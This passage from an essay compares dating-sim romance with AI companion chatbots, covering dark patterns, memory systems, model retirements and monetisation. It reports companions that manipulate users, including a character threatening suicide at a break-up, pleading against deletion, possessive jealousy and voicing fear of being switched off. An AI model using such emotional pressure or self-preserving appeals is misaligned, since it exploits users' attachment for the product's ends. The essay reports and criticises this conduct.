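- *Manufacturing intimacy* includes speeding up the relationship, claiming to understand the user deeply and claiming to be real. One woman's chatbot wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and thanked its "human partner" at the end. She asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes.
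- *Fostering co-dependency* includes asking the user for care, promising always to be there and ending message after message with a question. When a man told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what made it worry about that.
- *Violating relational boundaries* includes possessiveness, unwanted sexual remarks and picking fights. When a woman wanted to break up with a possessive character, it threatened to kill itself. She knew that it was not a real person, but the threat scared her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

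Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The term also covers older and simpler designs, such as a pop-up that makes users feel they are letting someone down by clicking "no". Manaka's reproach for a missed date in *LovePlus* relies on the same impulse, but it is a weaker example because Konami had already sold the game.

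The study shows that companions behave in these ways, but not that their companies intended it. The researchers saw only the messages, not the instructions or training behind them. Another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill character in a book that the woman had not read. The model may simply have been imitating that character. This doesn't excuse a product that lets a character threaten its user, but it suggests a different remedy than if the company had ordered the threat.

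Some participants wanted the same behaviour that others disliked. One man chose an app because it could make explicit images, while two women complained that their companions kept turning conversations towards sex. A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a nearby restaurant and said it had eaten there with colleagues. She knew it had made this up, but she no longer felt lonely. The same companion repeatedly made her swear that she loved it, and accused her of being unfaithful because she sat next to a male student in a scene they were role-playing.

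Sixteen participants are too few to show how common any of this is. A few had posted publicly about their companions and may have had unusually intense experiences. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share, and embarrassment may have affected what they said and who took part.

### What an open conversation can take away

The writer of a visual novel knows how the story ends. In a chatbot romance, the company, the persona's creator, the model and the user each supply part of the story, and it may have no planned ending. This gives the user more freedom, but nobody has to keep the story coherent. A writer who gives a character a dying father in chapter two will probably use him later, while a model may bring him up because the user seems sad and then never mention him again.

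Many games also remind players that a program is scoring their behavior. *The Language of Digital Love*, Brierley-Beare's article on romance in big-budget games, describes messages such as "Piper liked that", which appear on screen after a player says or does something in front of a companion. A chatbot without a visible score gives no such reminder, so users can more easily mistake its approval for a person's.

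Users may also no longer have to fear rejection. Kaffee and colleagues count this among the reasons people become attached to chatbots. But acceptance may mean less without the risk of rejection. According to her instructions, Mika "warms up very slowly", but a model that tends to agree with users may portray her as in love by the tenth message.

Chatbots can still turn people down. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion who angrily blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. This resembles a bomb in *Tokimeki Memorial* more than a real break-up, since she could repair the relationship with enough effort. Doing so often used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more.

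Finally, a game's romance ends. Brierley-Beare finds that love stories in series such as *Mass Effect* and *Dragon Age* usually build up to the characters admitting their love, and show little or nothing afterwards. Players may want more, but they have finished the game and can put it away. In a chatbot romance, the user can continue the conversation after the confession, though they may still get bored because the character can become repetitive.

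### Can a character choose the player?

Ntelia argues that a game character who says "I love you" does not love the player. She draws on Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that a lover wants another free person to love them in particular. In *Dragon Age: Origins*, a character falls in love with any player who takes the right actions, so the love is for what Ntelia calls a "generic other". On this view, the player doesn't love the character either, because love needs someone who can choose it. The player is attached to the character, as people are to a car they have spent years looking after.

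Ntelia accepts that players' feelings for characters are real, but not that they amount to love. Many players would disagree. Annika Waern collected forum posts in which players of the game said they were in love with a character. Some felt jealous when they saw pictures of him with other players' heroes. Their jealousy partly supports Ntelia's view, since they had noticed that he was just as devoted to those heroes.

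Ntelia also imagines a button that would make the person you love return your love forever. Even someone who badly wanted this might hesitate to press it, because they would always know the button was why they were loved. A user who writes "deeply in love with the user" into a companion's persona is doing something very similar.

A chatbot's declaration of love is less generic in one way, because it can mention the user's jokes, worries and move to Leeds, and so would make no sense to anyone else. Ntelia suggests that model-generated characters, which adapt in ways their designers do not directly control, could count as having intentions, but leaves open whether they could love.

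But a character can make a declaration that fits a user without having chosen that user. Ani is devoted to every new user from the start, and Mika would probably have answered the same confession from someone else in much the same way. The randomness in a model's replies doesn't amount to a choice either, just as a roll of a die doesn't.

The strongest defence of the chatbot is that people don't freely choose whom they love either. Ntelia concedes that biology, childhood and love stories all shape human love. A chatbot's feelings, if it had any, would therefore not be false just because training had produced them. However, a person in love can turn down other suitors, or leave. Most companions are available to anyone who opens the app, and their instructions give them little room to refuse a user or leave. On Ntelia's account, today's companions therefore still don't love their users, although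 a system with preferences of its own would be harder to judge.

This conclusion offers users little protection, because a person can become attached, and even dependent, without being loved back. It may not persuade them either. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. When he said he would find her right away, she decided that he probably did love her, although he was playing her boyfriend and so was unlikely to say no.

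## Memory, endings and control of the character

A character can refer to last week's conversation only if the software has kept a record of it. In a bishōjo game, that record is usually a small file on the player's machine. An AI companion's record is a growing collection of text on a company's server, and the company also controls the model that turns the text into a character.

### What a save file holds

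When the player saves, the game records his place in the script, each heroine's scores and a list of flags, which are on/off entries that show whether something has happened. Suppose the hero gives Haruka, the painter from the earlier scoring example, a sketchbook for her birthday. The program turns on a "sketchbook" flag and checks it in the last chapter. If it is on, Haruka says she has filled every page; otherwise, the program skips the line.

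Haruka therefore remembers only what a writer expected to matter, but she never gets a shared memory wrong unless the program has a bug.

The player can copy the file, keep it for twenty years and load it as often as he likes. If he regrets taking Haruka to the loud concert, he can load a save from the evening before, and for her the concert never happened. *Doki Doki Literature Club!* (2017), an American visual novel that parodies the genre, makes this control part of its plot. One heroine realises she is in a game and deletes the other girls. To stop her, the player has to find her file in the game's folder and delete it.

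### How a chatbot recalls a detail

The simplest way for the software to remind a model of earlier conversations is to keep a running summary. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used one in an experiment at Google DeepMind. At the end of each day, a model rewrote its summary of all the conversations so far, and the software added the new version to the next day's system prompt.

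After some months a summary becomes too crowded to hold every detail. Many systems therefore combine the latest messages and a summary with a store of separate facts, which the software searches before each reply. Here is how Mika, the invented bakery owner, might remember a detail for six weeks:

1. In early March, the user mentions that their sister Nora can't eat walnuts.
2. After the conversation, the software asks a language model to pick out facts worth keeping. The model writes "The user's sister Nora is allergic to walnuts", and the software stores this note with the date.
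3. Another program converts the note into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. In mid-April, the user writes, "It's Nora's birthday on Saturday and I need a cake." The software converts this message into numbers as well and compares it with every stored note.
5. The software adds the closest notes to the hidden text, and the model writes Mika's reply: "Saturday? You could have told me sooner. Fine. No walnuts."

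A common way to compare two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom half corrects for the size of the numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the sentences are mostly unrelated. In this invented example, the software retrieves every note that scores at least 0.5.

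| Stored note | "It's Nora's birthday on Saturday and I need a cake" | "What should I bake for Saturday?" |
|---|---|---|
| Nora is allergic to walnuts | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| The user made sourdough in January | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| The user's manager is called Phil | 0.11 | 0.08 |

When the user sends the first message, the software retrieves the note about Nora. The second message doesn't mention her, so the software retrieves the note about sourdough instead, and Mika may suggest a coffee and walnut cake. The allergy is still stored, but Mika seems to the user to have forgotten it.

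*Not Forgotten* (2026) shows how much a talking robot head's suggestions depended on its database of facts about each participant. The robot suggested ordering ramen to someone whose notes mentioned it, but suggested pizza to everyone when the database was off.

### False and badly timed memories

A false memory can begin in step 2. If the model misreads the message and writes "The user is allergic to walnuts", Mika may refuse to sell them walnut bread in May. The model can also invent a memory without any note. If the user asks whether Mika remembers the day they met, it may describe a wet Tuesday and a broken umbrella. The user can't tell from the reply whether a memory came from a saved note. *Where the Evidence Lives* notes that research on companions has mostly measured the relationship from the user's side, without checking whether anything in the system supports what the companion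 says about it.

Even a correct stored note about a user may have no effect on a chatbot's advice. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated one user of a mental-health chatbot over 30 sessions. One version of the chatbot, running on ChatGPT 5.4-mini, made 56 recommendations. A program compared these with the stored notes and classified two as following from the notes, two as contradicting them and 52 as neither. Many of the 52 may still have been sensible, since advice such as "go for a walk" is often good for any user.

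Users also complain when a companion brings up accurate memories at the wrong time. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them mainly about memory. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked if she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink on a hot day and got a reminder that she avoided cold ones. In a role-play, a character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user about a fear of thunder that she had once mentioned.

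The memories people liked tended to be small. One companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet, without saying that it remembered. Another silently put the user's hand in his pocket, as he had done before.

Guo and colleagues turned the complaints into instructions for a model. Before using a memory, the model should check things like whether it is still true and whether the user has closed the subject. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it or ask the user first. Two language models compared 400 pairs of replies and on balance preferred those written with the instructions, but no users have judged the replies yet.

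### Does memory make people feel closer?

It seems obvious that a companion who remembers will feel closer than one who doesn't. Two large experiments found little sign of this.

Akbulut and colleagues had 992 adults talk to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had the running summary, another group's had a profile from a questionnaire, and the third group's started afresh every day. People clearly noticed when the chatbot knew about them. But all three groups came to feel closer to it at about the same rate, and average closeness was 4.18 with the summary and 4.16 with no information. Coming back every day apparently mattered more than what the chatbot remembered. Memory may have affected behaviour slightly, because the number of personal details people revealed rose faster in the group with the summary. However, this result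 was exploratory, and people in that group did not report confiding more.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a longer trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly decided whether the chatbot could see earlier chats. Memory didn't make it more likeable or engaging, but did move people's view of it from "tool" towards "friend" by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between a warm model that sought a relationship and a cold one that avoided it was over 14 points. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm model rated it as about 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one, so a friendly tone can apparently give the impression of memory.

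Two smaller studies are more favourable to memory, but their evidence is weaker. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, people whose chatbot had memory tended to feel better understood, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some people whose chatbot lacked memory asked for one that could look back over past conversations. Sharma reports in a master's thesis, *Human-AI Friendship*, that people felt closer to Replika than to another chatbot, Kuki, and attributes this to Replika's memory, but the two products differ in many other ways.

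A promise to remember can make people less comfortable talking to a chatbot. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that called itself a companion and promised to remember with one that called itself a stranger and promised to forget. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people were more comfortable talking to the stranger. When it was about hobbies, they enjoyed the companion more. Dating sims also start with hobbies rather than painful subjects such as past break-ups.

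The researchers had in fact also logged what people told the "stranger", though they did not read it. A chatbot character can promise to forget a conversation and then act as if it has, but the company may still keep the text.

None of these participants had chosen their chatbot as a partner, and four weeks is short for a relationship. Memory may matter more once users have a long history to lose. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites earlier research in which users experienced forgotten details and service outages as disruptions to a relationship rather than as technical faults. Both sets of results would make sense if people hardly notice what memory adds in the first month but mind very much when it fails many months later.

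### Users who keep their own copy

Some people therefore keep their own records of the relationship. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied people whose partners were general-purpose chatbots, using about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Many kept "memory documents" outside the chatbot, with milestones, old discussions and descriptions of the companion's character. These documents had to be trimmed regularly because the chatbot could take in only a limited amount of text. One woman saved a companion's statement about who he was "in case I need to remind him".

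Sometimes the companion asked for such a document or said it was afraid of disappearing. Several people took these messages as a sign of an instinct for self-preservation, and the messages often strengthened the bond. Another possible explanation is that the model's training text contains many stories about machines that fear being switched off.

A user can copy a memory document, like a save file, and use it to "port" the companion to another company's model. A save file is loaded into the same game, but a different model will interpret the document's record of the companion's history and description of its manner differently. Participants found Anthropic's Claude kind but less spontaneous than their companions had been on GPT-4o, while Grok behaved like a "frat-boy".

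### Routes and replay

A route in a visual novel usually ends with a confession or a farewell, followed by the credits, and on the next playthrough the hero falls in love with a different character.

Azuma argued that branching routes give players two ways of seeing the story. Within a route, the hero meets the one woman meant for him, and the player may cry over her. But the player also knows that the program contains several other women equally "meant" for the same hero, and he wants to see every branch. In Azuma's account, players hold both attitudes and feel no need to reconcile them. Replaying the game therefore regularly reminds players that someone wrote the heroine's love and made it depend on minor choices, such as one at lunch.

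Some games use that reminder to draw players further in. In *Clannad*, the player must help the other heroines in their own routes before reaching the final ending, and scenes from a dreamlike second world suggest that the hero's repeated lives are part of the plot. The player's hours of rereading become something he has done for the main heroine. In other games, a heroine he doesn't choose may have to face an illness he could have helped her through. Knowing how the branches work could make him feel worse about choosing.

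An ending limits how much there is to do. If a game has five routes of about ten hours each, a player who reads everything will run out of new dialogue after roughly fifty hours.

A player's feelings may last much longer than the game. Galbraith writes that merchandise extends a player's interactions with a favourite character and helps to legitimise the connection. The surveys of anime fans also found many who loved a character from a series, and most series end. So an ending seems to limit use more reliably than it limits attachment. This matters for dependence, although a player can always buy the next game. No study seems to have followed players after a game ends to see whether they grieve, move on to another heroine or stop playing.

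### No ending to reach

*LovePlus* showed in 2009 that a bishōjo game could do without an ending, and Galbraith told VICE that the genre was moving towards a point where "the game doesn't have to end". Companion chatbots are open-ended from the start, since a persona rarely specifies how the relationship ends.

A user can ask for an ending, and the model will write one in which Mika might sell the bakery and wave from a train. But if the user types "hello" the next morning, she will answer. The software doesn't mark the story as over, so the user has to decide to stop while the character is still available.

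Otherwise, the ending comes from outside the story. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* lists access restrictions, model changes, outages and service closures. The character usually can't prepare the user for these, because whoever wrote the persona didn't know about them.

### When the company takes the character away

#### Gatebox and Hatsune Miku

In November 2018, Akihiko Kondo held a wedding in Tokyo with Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer with long turquoise twin tails. The wedding cost around $18,000, according to VICE, and the marriage has no legal force. At home, Kondo had a Gatebox, a glass cylinder that projected a small moving image of Miku and let him exchange simple phrases with her.

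Gatebox's maker ended the Miku service in March 2020. Kondo said goodbye to her before he left for work, and when he came home the device showed a network error. He still owned the machine, but it could not run Miku without the company's servers.

Kondo said afterwards that he still loved Miku. He had been a fan for about ten years before the wedding, and she also existed in thousands of songs, in concerts and as dolls, one of which he kept at home. Closing one service could therefore remove her voice from his living room but not the character. When a companion exists in only one app, closing that app removes the character as well.

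The Gatebox character was much simpler than today's chatbots, so this kind of loss can happen with any character that runs on someone else's computer, even one that doesn't use a language model.

#### Replika

In February 2023, Replika's developer stopped the app's companions from taking part in erotic role-play. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children. The companions kept their names, faces and stored histories, but they now turned down affectionate messages that they would have accepted a week before. Many users wrote on Reddit that their partner had become cold or had been replaced, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

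De Freitas and colleagues later studied posts about the change and ran experiments on similar cases. They concluded that people mourned largely because they thought the companion was no longer the same individual, and that they valued the "new" one less. Upset users are more likely to post than contented ones, so the Reddit data don't measure what share of users grieved. In another study that De Freitas describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

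Users don't all understand such a loss in the same way. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites a study of the closure of Soulmate AI, a smaller companion app. Some users saw it as a technical deletion, and others as the death of a person.

#### GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and many people had become attached to characters that ran on it. Wu gives the dates up to early 2026. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) give the later dates, which concern the API that developers use to access the model from their own programs.

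| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT. After protests, OpenAI brings it back for paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models during emotional conversations, whichever model the user has chosen |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
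| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled end of the first API version |
| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled end of GPT-4o in the API |

Users had no warning of the first removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and described the old model as a friend of the heart. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes others who wished they had been able to say goodbye. One had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, Rui's identity depended on one model's way of talking as well as on his name and their shared history. By contrast, people who port their companions treat the character as a set of traits that can survive a change of model.

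It is harder to say what had changed. Protesters called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. Some people in Lee and colleagues' study missed GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, which a test of empathy might not pick up. Others welcomed GPT-5, and one was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". On the Reddit forum the researchers studied, the mood had been slowly improving before GPT-5 came out and slowly worsened afterwards.

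OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and control over tone. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still several hundred thousand people. Most users could not choose GPT-4o because they had no paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, left ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

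OpenAI also had a reason to want users to be less attached to its models. It had listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* goes further, arguing that any model that can lead its users to campaign against its retirement is a safety problem. Protesters could answer that ending a relationship abruptly is a poor way to treat someone's reliance on it. They had about two weeks' notice the second time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

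Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used the language model GPT-4o mini to sort them. Besides wanting GPT-4o back, people objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions and questioned whether the replacements were adequate. Wu concludes that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. The hashtag selects people who wanted to keep GPT-4o, so the posts show their reasons but not how many users shared them.

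The campaign was still going in October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it answers. According to 量子位, the supporter compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. Users could then keep the model, much as players keep a game disc, and use it with their memory documents. But few people own a computer that could run such a model, and OpenAI could not withdraw it if it proved harmful.

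Wu notes that in February 2026 OpenAI removed from the API the updated version that ChatGPT had used, and that the newest fixed version left there was from November 2024. After that, users could still rebuild a companion through the API, but only with an older model than the one they had known.

#### Companions deleted in China

In July 2026, many Chinese users lost their AI companions. New national rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen, two of the country's largest AI apps, disabled user-made characters by that date. Doubao's users could still view their data until 15 October, but Qwen's were to lose their characters' settings and old conversations.

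*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes a woman who runs a hotpot restaurant and had an AI partner called Ai Rui. On the last evening, he asked for her beef stew. She told him to wait until she got home, and the app replied that the character no longer existed and could not receive messages. Like Kondo, she had known the date in advance, but she had been too busy to think about it. A student who tried to move her partner elsewhere couldn't export the chats because another user had created the character.

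Some users saved years of conversation as screenshots or loaded it into programs on their own computers. Others thought a companion moved elsewhere would not be the same one and preferred to let it go. Several users who complained to the platforms said they were defending their "digital intellectual property" and denied any emotional dependence. They may have meant it, but the new rules targeted emotional dependence, so admitting to it would have weakened their case. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes a woman who cried for days, and users told Sixth Tone of an "emotional void".

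### Players who claim a say

Many newer romance games also run on company servers, which gives studios the same power over their characters. Konami closed *LovePlus Every*, a phone version of its 2009 game, in August 2020, less than a year after launch, though the original cartridges still work.

Studios can also rewrite a character while people are playing. CASTAC's *Can You Hear Me Now?*, an article on an anthropology blog, describes how Chinese women respond to this in otome games such as *Love and Deepspace*. The male characters are scripted, and the player starts a conversation by tapping a ready-made line, such as one about feeling low because of work. The characters remember her birthday, mention what she said last time and message her if she stays away. One player, who spends about two hours a day in her game, joked that real boyfriends were less thoughtful.

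The article argues that this constant attention leads players to expect the same from the studio. They object when an update changes a personality they had grown attached to, or when a line of dialogue seems sexist. In one case they protested against a character's pose because it resembled a degrading picture from a well-known manga. Some want an apology and others want the scene removed. One player said her favourite character "would be heartbroken" to see how the company treated its customers.

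Studios usually answer players' comments with a form letter promising to pass them on, even though they say that every voice matters. Players who take comfort in a character's scripted lines find these letters insulting.

Their claim to the character is not a legal one, and a studio cannot satisfy every complaint, because some fans want opposite things. But these players can protest together, because they all received the same pose and line. If an AI companion such as Mika becomes colder one evening, her user may not know whether the company changed the model, the software failed to retrieve a note, or the colder wording came up by chance.

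## How companies earn money and optimise for engagement

A company that can change a character overnight has reason to make changes that bring in money, so it matters what its customers pay for.

| Business | What customers pay for | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|
| Classic bishōjo game | One copy, at 7,000 to 10,000 yen, and merchandise | A new game or a new figurine |
| Live romance game | Random draws for limited cards | Another event with new cards |
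| Companion app | A subscription, virtual currency and gifts | Renewals, upgrades and further purchases |

### One price for the whole story

Galbraith's figures from 2009 suggest that devoted players bought a lot of games. If 250,000 people had made up the whole market of 25 billion yen, each would have spent 100,000 yen a year, enough for 10 to 14 games. They probably bought fewer than that, since some sales went to occasional buyers. About 200 makers competed for this money. A small studio that sold 5,000 copies at 8,000 yen each took in 40 million yen before the shops' share, and had to release another game to keep earning.

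A bishōjo game studio wanted players to love the heroine because they might then buy its next game or a hugging pillow with her picture on it. But it earned no more when someone spent longer playing a game he had already bought, and another fifty hours of story would have been expensive to write and record.

### What a gacha draw costs

*Love and Deepspace* is an otome game for phones by the Chinese company Papergames, which publishes it abroad as Infold. It is free to download and sells gacha, random draws named after Japanese capsule-toy machines. TechNode's *Chinese female-targeted game developer Papergames earned $0.95 billion revenue in 2024* (2025) cites an estimate that the game earned about 6 billion yuan ($820 million) worldwide in 2024. At 2009 exchange rates, that is about three times the annual market for erotic computer games that Galbraith described.

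The data company AppMagic gives a lower estimate of $933.7 million for the game's first two years, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Love and Deepspace celebrates second anniversary as $1bn milestone draws near* (2026). AppMagic leaves out the separate Android stores in China and direct sales to players, which probably explains most of the gap. AppMagic's total had passed $1 billion by about May 2026, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest*.

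In *Love and Deepspace*, players draw cards called Memories from a pool. The most valuable have five stars and feature one of the love interests, and some are available only during an event that lasts about two weeks. According to a notice for one event, players would not be able to buy the two featured cards afterwards or find them in the permanent pool.

jovixie.pages.dev's *How to get Zayne Everlasting Wish in Love and Deepspace*, a player guide, explains the odds for another event. If a player has had no five-star card in 60 draws, her chance is 10% on the 61st draw and rises by ten percentage points with each further draw, until the 70th is certain to succeed. The five-star card has a 50% chance of being the featured one. If it is a different card, her next five-star card will be the featured one.

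Suppose each of the first 60 draws has a 1% chance of giving a five-star card, and a draw costs $2. The chance and the price are both invented. The probability of failing 60 times in a row is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of players would have a five-star card after 60 draws.

| Draws made | Chance of at least one five-star card |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 60 | 45% |
| 61 | 51% |
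| 65 | 92% |
| 70 | 100% |

With these odds, a five-star card takes about 47 draws on average. Half of players need a second five-star card to get the featured one, which raises the average to about 71 draws, or $142. The most a player can need is 140 draws, or $280. The rules vary between events. One event in August 2026 guaranteed a pair of featured cards within 150 draws, according to the Google Play listing for *Love and Deepspace*.

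Players call such a guarantee a "pity system". According to *Gacha Game* (2022), an economics paper, it began with *Granblue Fantasy* in 2016, and in earlier gacha games the odds stayed the same however often a player failed. At a constant 1%, about a quarter of players would still have no five-star card after 140 draws. The guarantee protects players from the worst luck, but it also gives someone who has failed 55 times a reason to continue, because her odds are about to improve. If she stops, her failed draws count towards the next event, giving her a head start.

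In *Genshin Impact*, a popular adventure game, the rising odds matter more than the guarantee after 90 draws. KeqingMains, a reference site run by players, explains that the odds go up before the guarantee, so far fewer players need it than the 58% given in *Gacha Game*. That figure is the chance of failing 90 times if the odds stay at 0.6% (0.994⁹⁰).

Economists often use prospect theory, which holds that people give small chances too much weight, to explain the appeal of paying for a chance at an item. Many people who would pay $2 for a chance at an illustration of a male character would not pay $142 to buy it outright.

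#### The sixth boyfriend

Live games depend on repeated spending, so players can punish a studio quickly. Infold planned to add a sixth love interest, Valko, to *Love and Deepspace* in July 2026. PocketGamer.biz's *Love and Deepspace hits record low with 68% spending decline* (2026) reports complaints from hundreds of thousands of players. Some did not want another man in the cast, and others suspected that Infold had not designed him for women. A file labelled "A-0731" also led to theories that he was a reference to Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that experimented on people during the Second World War.

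Infold withdrew Valko just before the update. Afterwards, a petition to bring him back also gathered hundreds of thousands of signatures. AppMagic estimates that players spent $10.3 million in July, down from $32.4 million in June and less than half the previous monthly low. Constantin (2026), in *A game deleted a character in 8 days. Revenue fell 74%*, gives a higher figure of $38 million for spending before the drop.

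The fall does not show how many players were boycotting the game, because the update had also lost its main attraction and people on both sides of the dispute had a reason to be angry. But Infold promised never to add another love interest, and buyers of a finished game would have had little power to get such a promise.

### Subscriptions, currency and gifts

Companion apps are a smaller business than their publicity suggests. Rauh and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report that the apps were on track to earn $120 million in 2025, much less than *Love and Deepspace* alone had made the year before. The figure probably covers only dedicated apps and so leaves out what people pay for general assistants they use as companions.

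A visual novel can show the same line a million times for almost nothing, but a chatbot company pays for computing every time the model writes a reply. A subscriber who talks for five hours a day pays the same as one who talks for five minutes, but costs the company more. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore mainly needs people to renew, and very long conversations may lose it money. Advertising and limits on free messages change these incentives. HiWaifu shows a full-screen video advertisement whenever a user opens a chat, so it can earn money from each visit.

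All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested also use a virtual currency, which makes it harder for users to keep track of what they spend. If a coat for the character costs 120 gems and the app sells gems in packs of 100, for example, the user has to buy 200. The 80 left over are a reason to look for something else to buy.

Replika sells clothes and furniture as gifts for the character, who responds happily when the user buys something. Users pay real money for these gifts, whereas a dating sim player who has bought the game pays nothing more when the hero gives Haruka a sketchbook. Replika's character also appears in the background of the subscription page.

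### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues studied how companion apps encourage people to pay and to return. In November 2025 they examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, the most widely used apps that met their criteria. One researcher followed a script for each app and recorded the screen.

In the first round, the researcher signed up and created a character. In the second, the researcher tried the free features, looked through the settings and sent a few messages. In the third, the researcher bought currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived and how the character reacted afterwards.

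The whole team then annotated the first round. In the second and third rounds, two members independently annotated each app and compared notes. The team defined a dark pattern as an interface that manipulates information or choices to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. This is broader than Zagal and colleagues' definition, which depends on the designer's intent.

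| App | Information-flow dark patterns | Choice-architecture dark patterns | Other dark patterns | Humanlike features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

These numbers are totals of marked instances in the recordings, so a trick that appears on several screens can be counted several times. An app with more screens also has more to mark, so the table is a poor guide to which app is worst.

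*Information flow* concerns what the user learns and when. Some apps made misleading claims, for example that a character had "infinite" memory. Others did not explain what a subscription included, or listed a feature as free but put its limits in small print.

*Choice architecture* is how an app presents the user's options. In 53 of the 100 instances, one option was more prominent than another, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Linky put its free daily currency on the subscription page, so users saw the prices whenever they collected it. Paradot announced that the character was forming memories, but when the researcher tried to read them, it showed an upgrade offer.

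The humanlike features included 61 suggestions that a character had feelings or other inner states and 46 that it could act in the physical world, for example by going out for coffee. The researchers traced 84 instances to text or pictures that a model had generated and 67 to the interface, but could not tell which was responsible for the other 20. An app's designers can therefore make a character seem alive without changing the model. Replika, for example, has a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

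Linky, Paradot and Replika have relationship levels, as Ani does, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". The same three give users currency for opening the app each day. Only Linky has gacha, in which users spend currency on random cards of varying rarity. It also has slot-machine games and sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Some notifications seemed to come from human users and others from characters, and the researchers could not always tell which.

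When the researcher told each character about plans to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged the user not to go and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's was only slightly reproachful, and Paradot sent a portrait without any text. These were single messages, so they provide little evidence of how often each app's character pleads. The experiments on goodbyes suggest that open pleading can drive customers away.

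#### Where the annotators disagreed

The annotators disagreed on 4 of the information-flow instances, 8 of the choice-architecture instances, 5 of the humanlike features and 11 of the other dark patterns. They usually disagreed about where ordinary selling becomes manipulation. They were unsure, for example, about some advertisements, rewards for inviting friends and a character's thanks after a purchase. They also disagreed about whether offering gacha without a warning was a dark pattern, and whether a picture of a brain beside a character's "memory" made it too humanlike.

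The annotators rarely disagreed, but they all worked from the same definitions, so their agreement doesn't prove that the instances harmed anyone. In Google Play reviews, some users praised the apps' humanlike features and said their companion felt like a real person. Complaints about crashes, forgetful characters and other technical problems were easier to find than complaints about manipulation, though users may not notice successful manipulation.

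The study covers a new user's first days with the apps, and the researchers signed up as a man looking for a female character. They did not investigate how the companies train their models. Anyone who opens an app can see its buttons, but not why the software chose one reply over another.

### Learning from sales and from conversations

A bishōjo game studio learns slowly which characters players like. Suppose it thinks a heroine who teases the hero would be popular. It writes her scenes, draws and records her, and puts the game on sale. Months later it knows how many copies and figurines it has sold, but poor sales might be due to the heroine, the cover or a rival game released the same week. The studio has to wait until its next game to try another guess.

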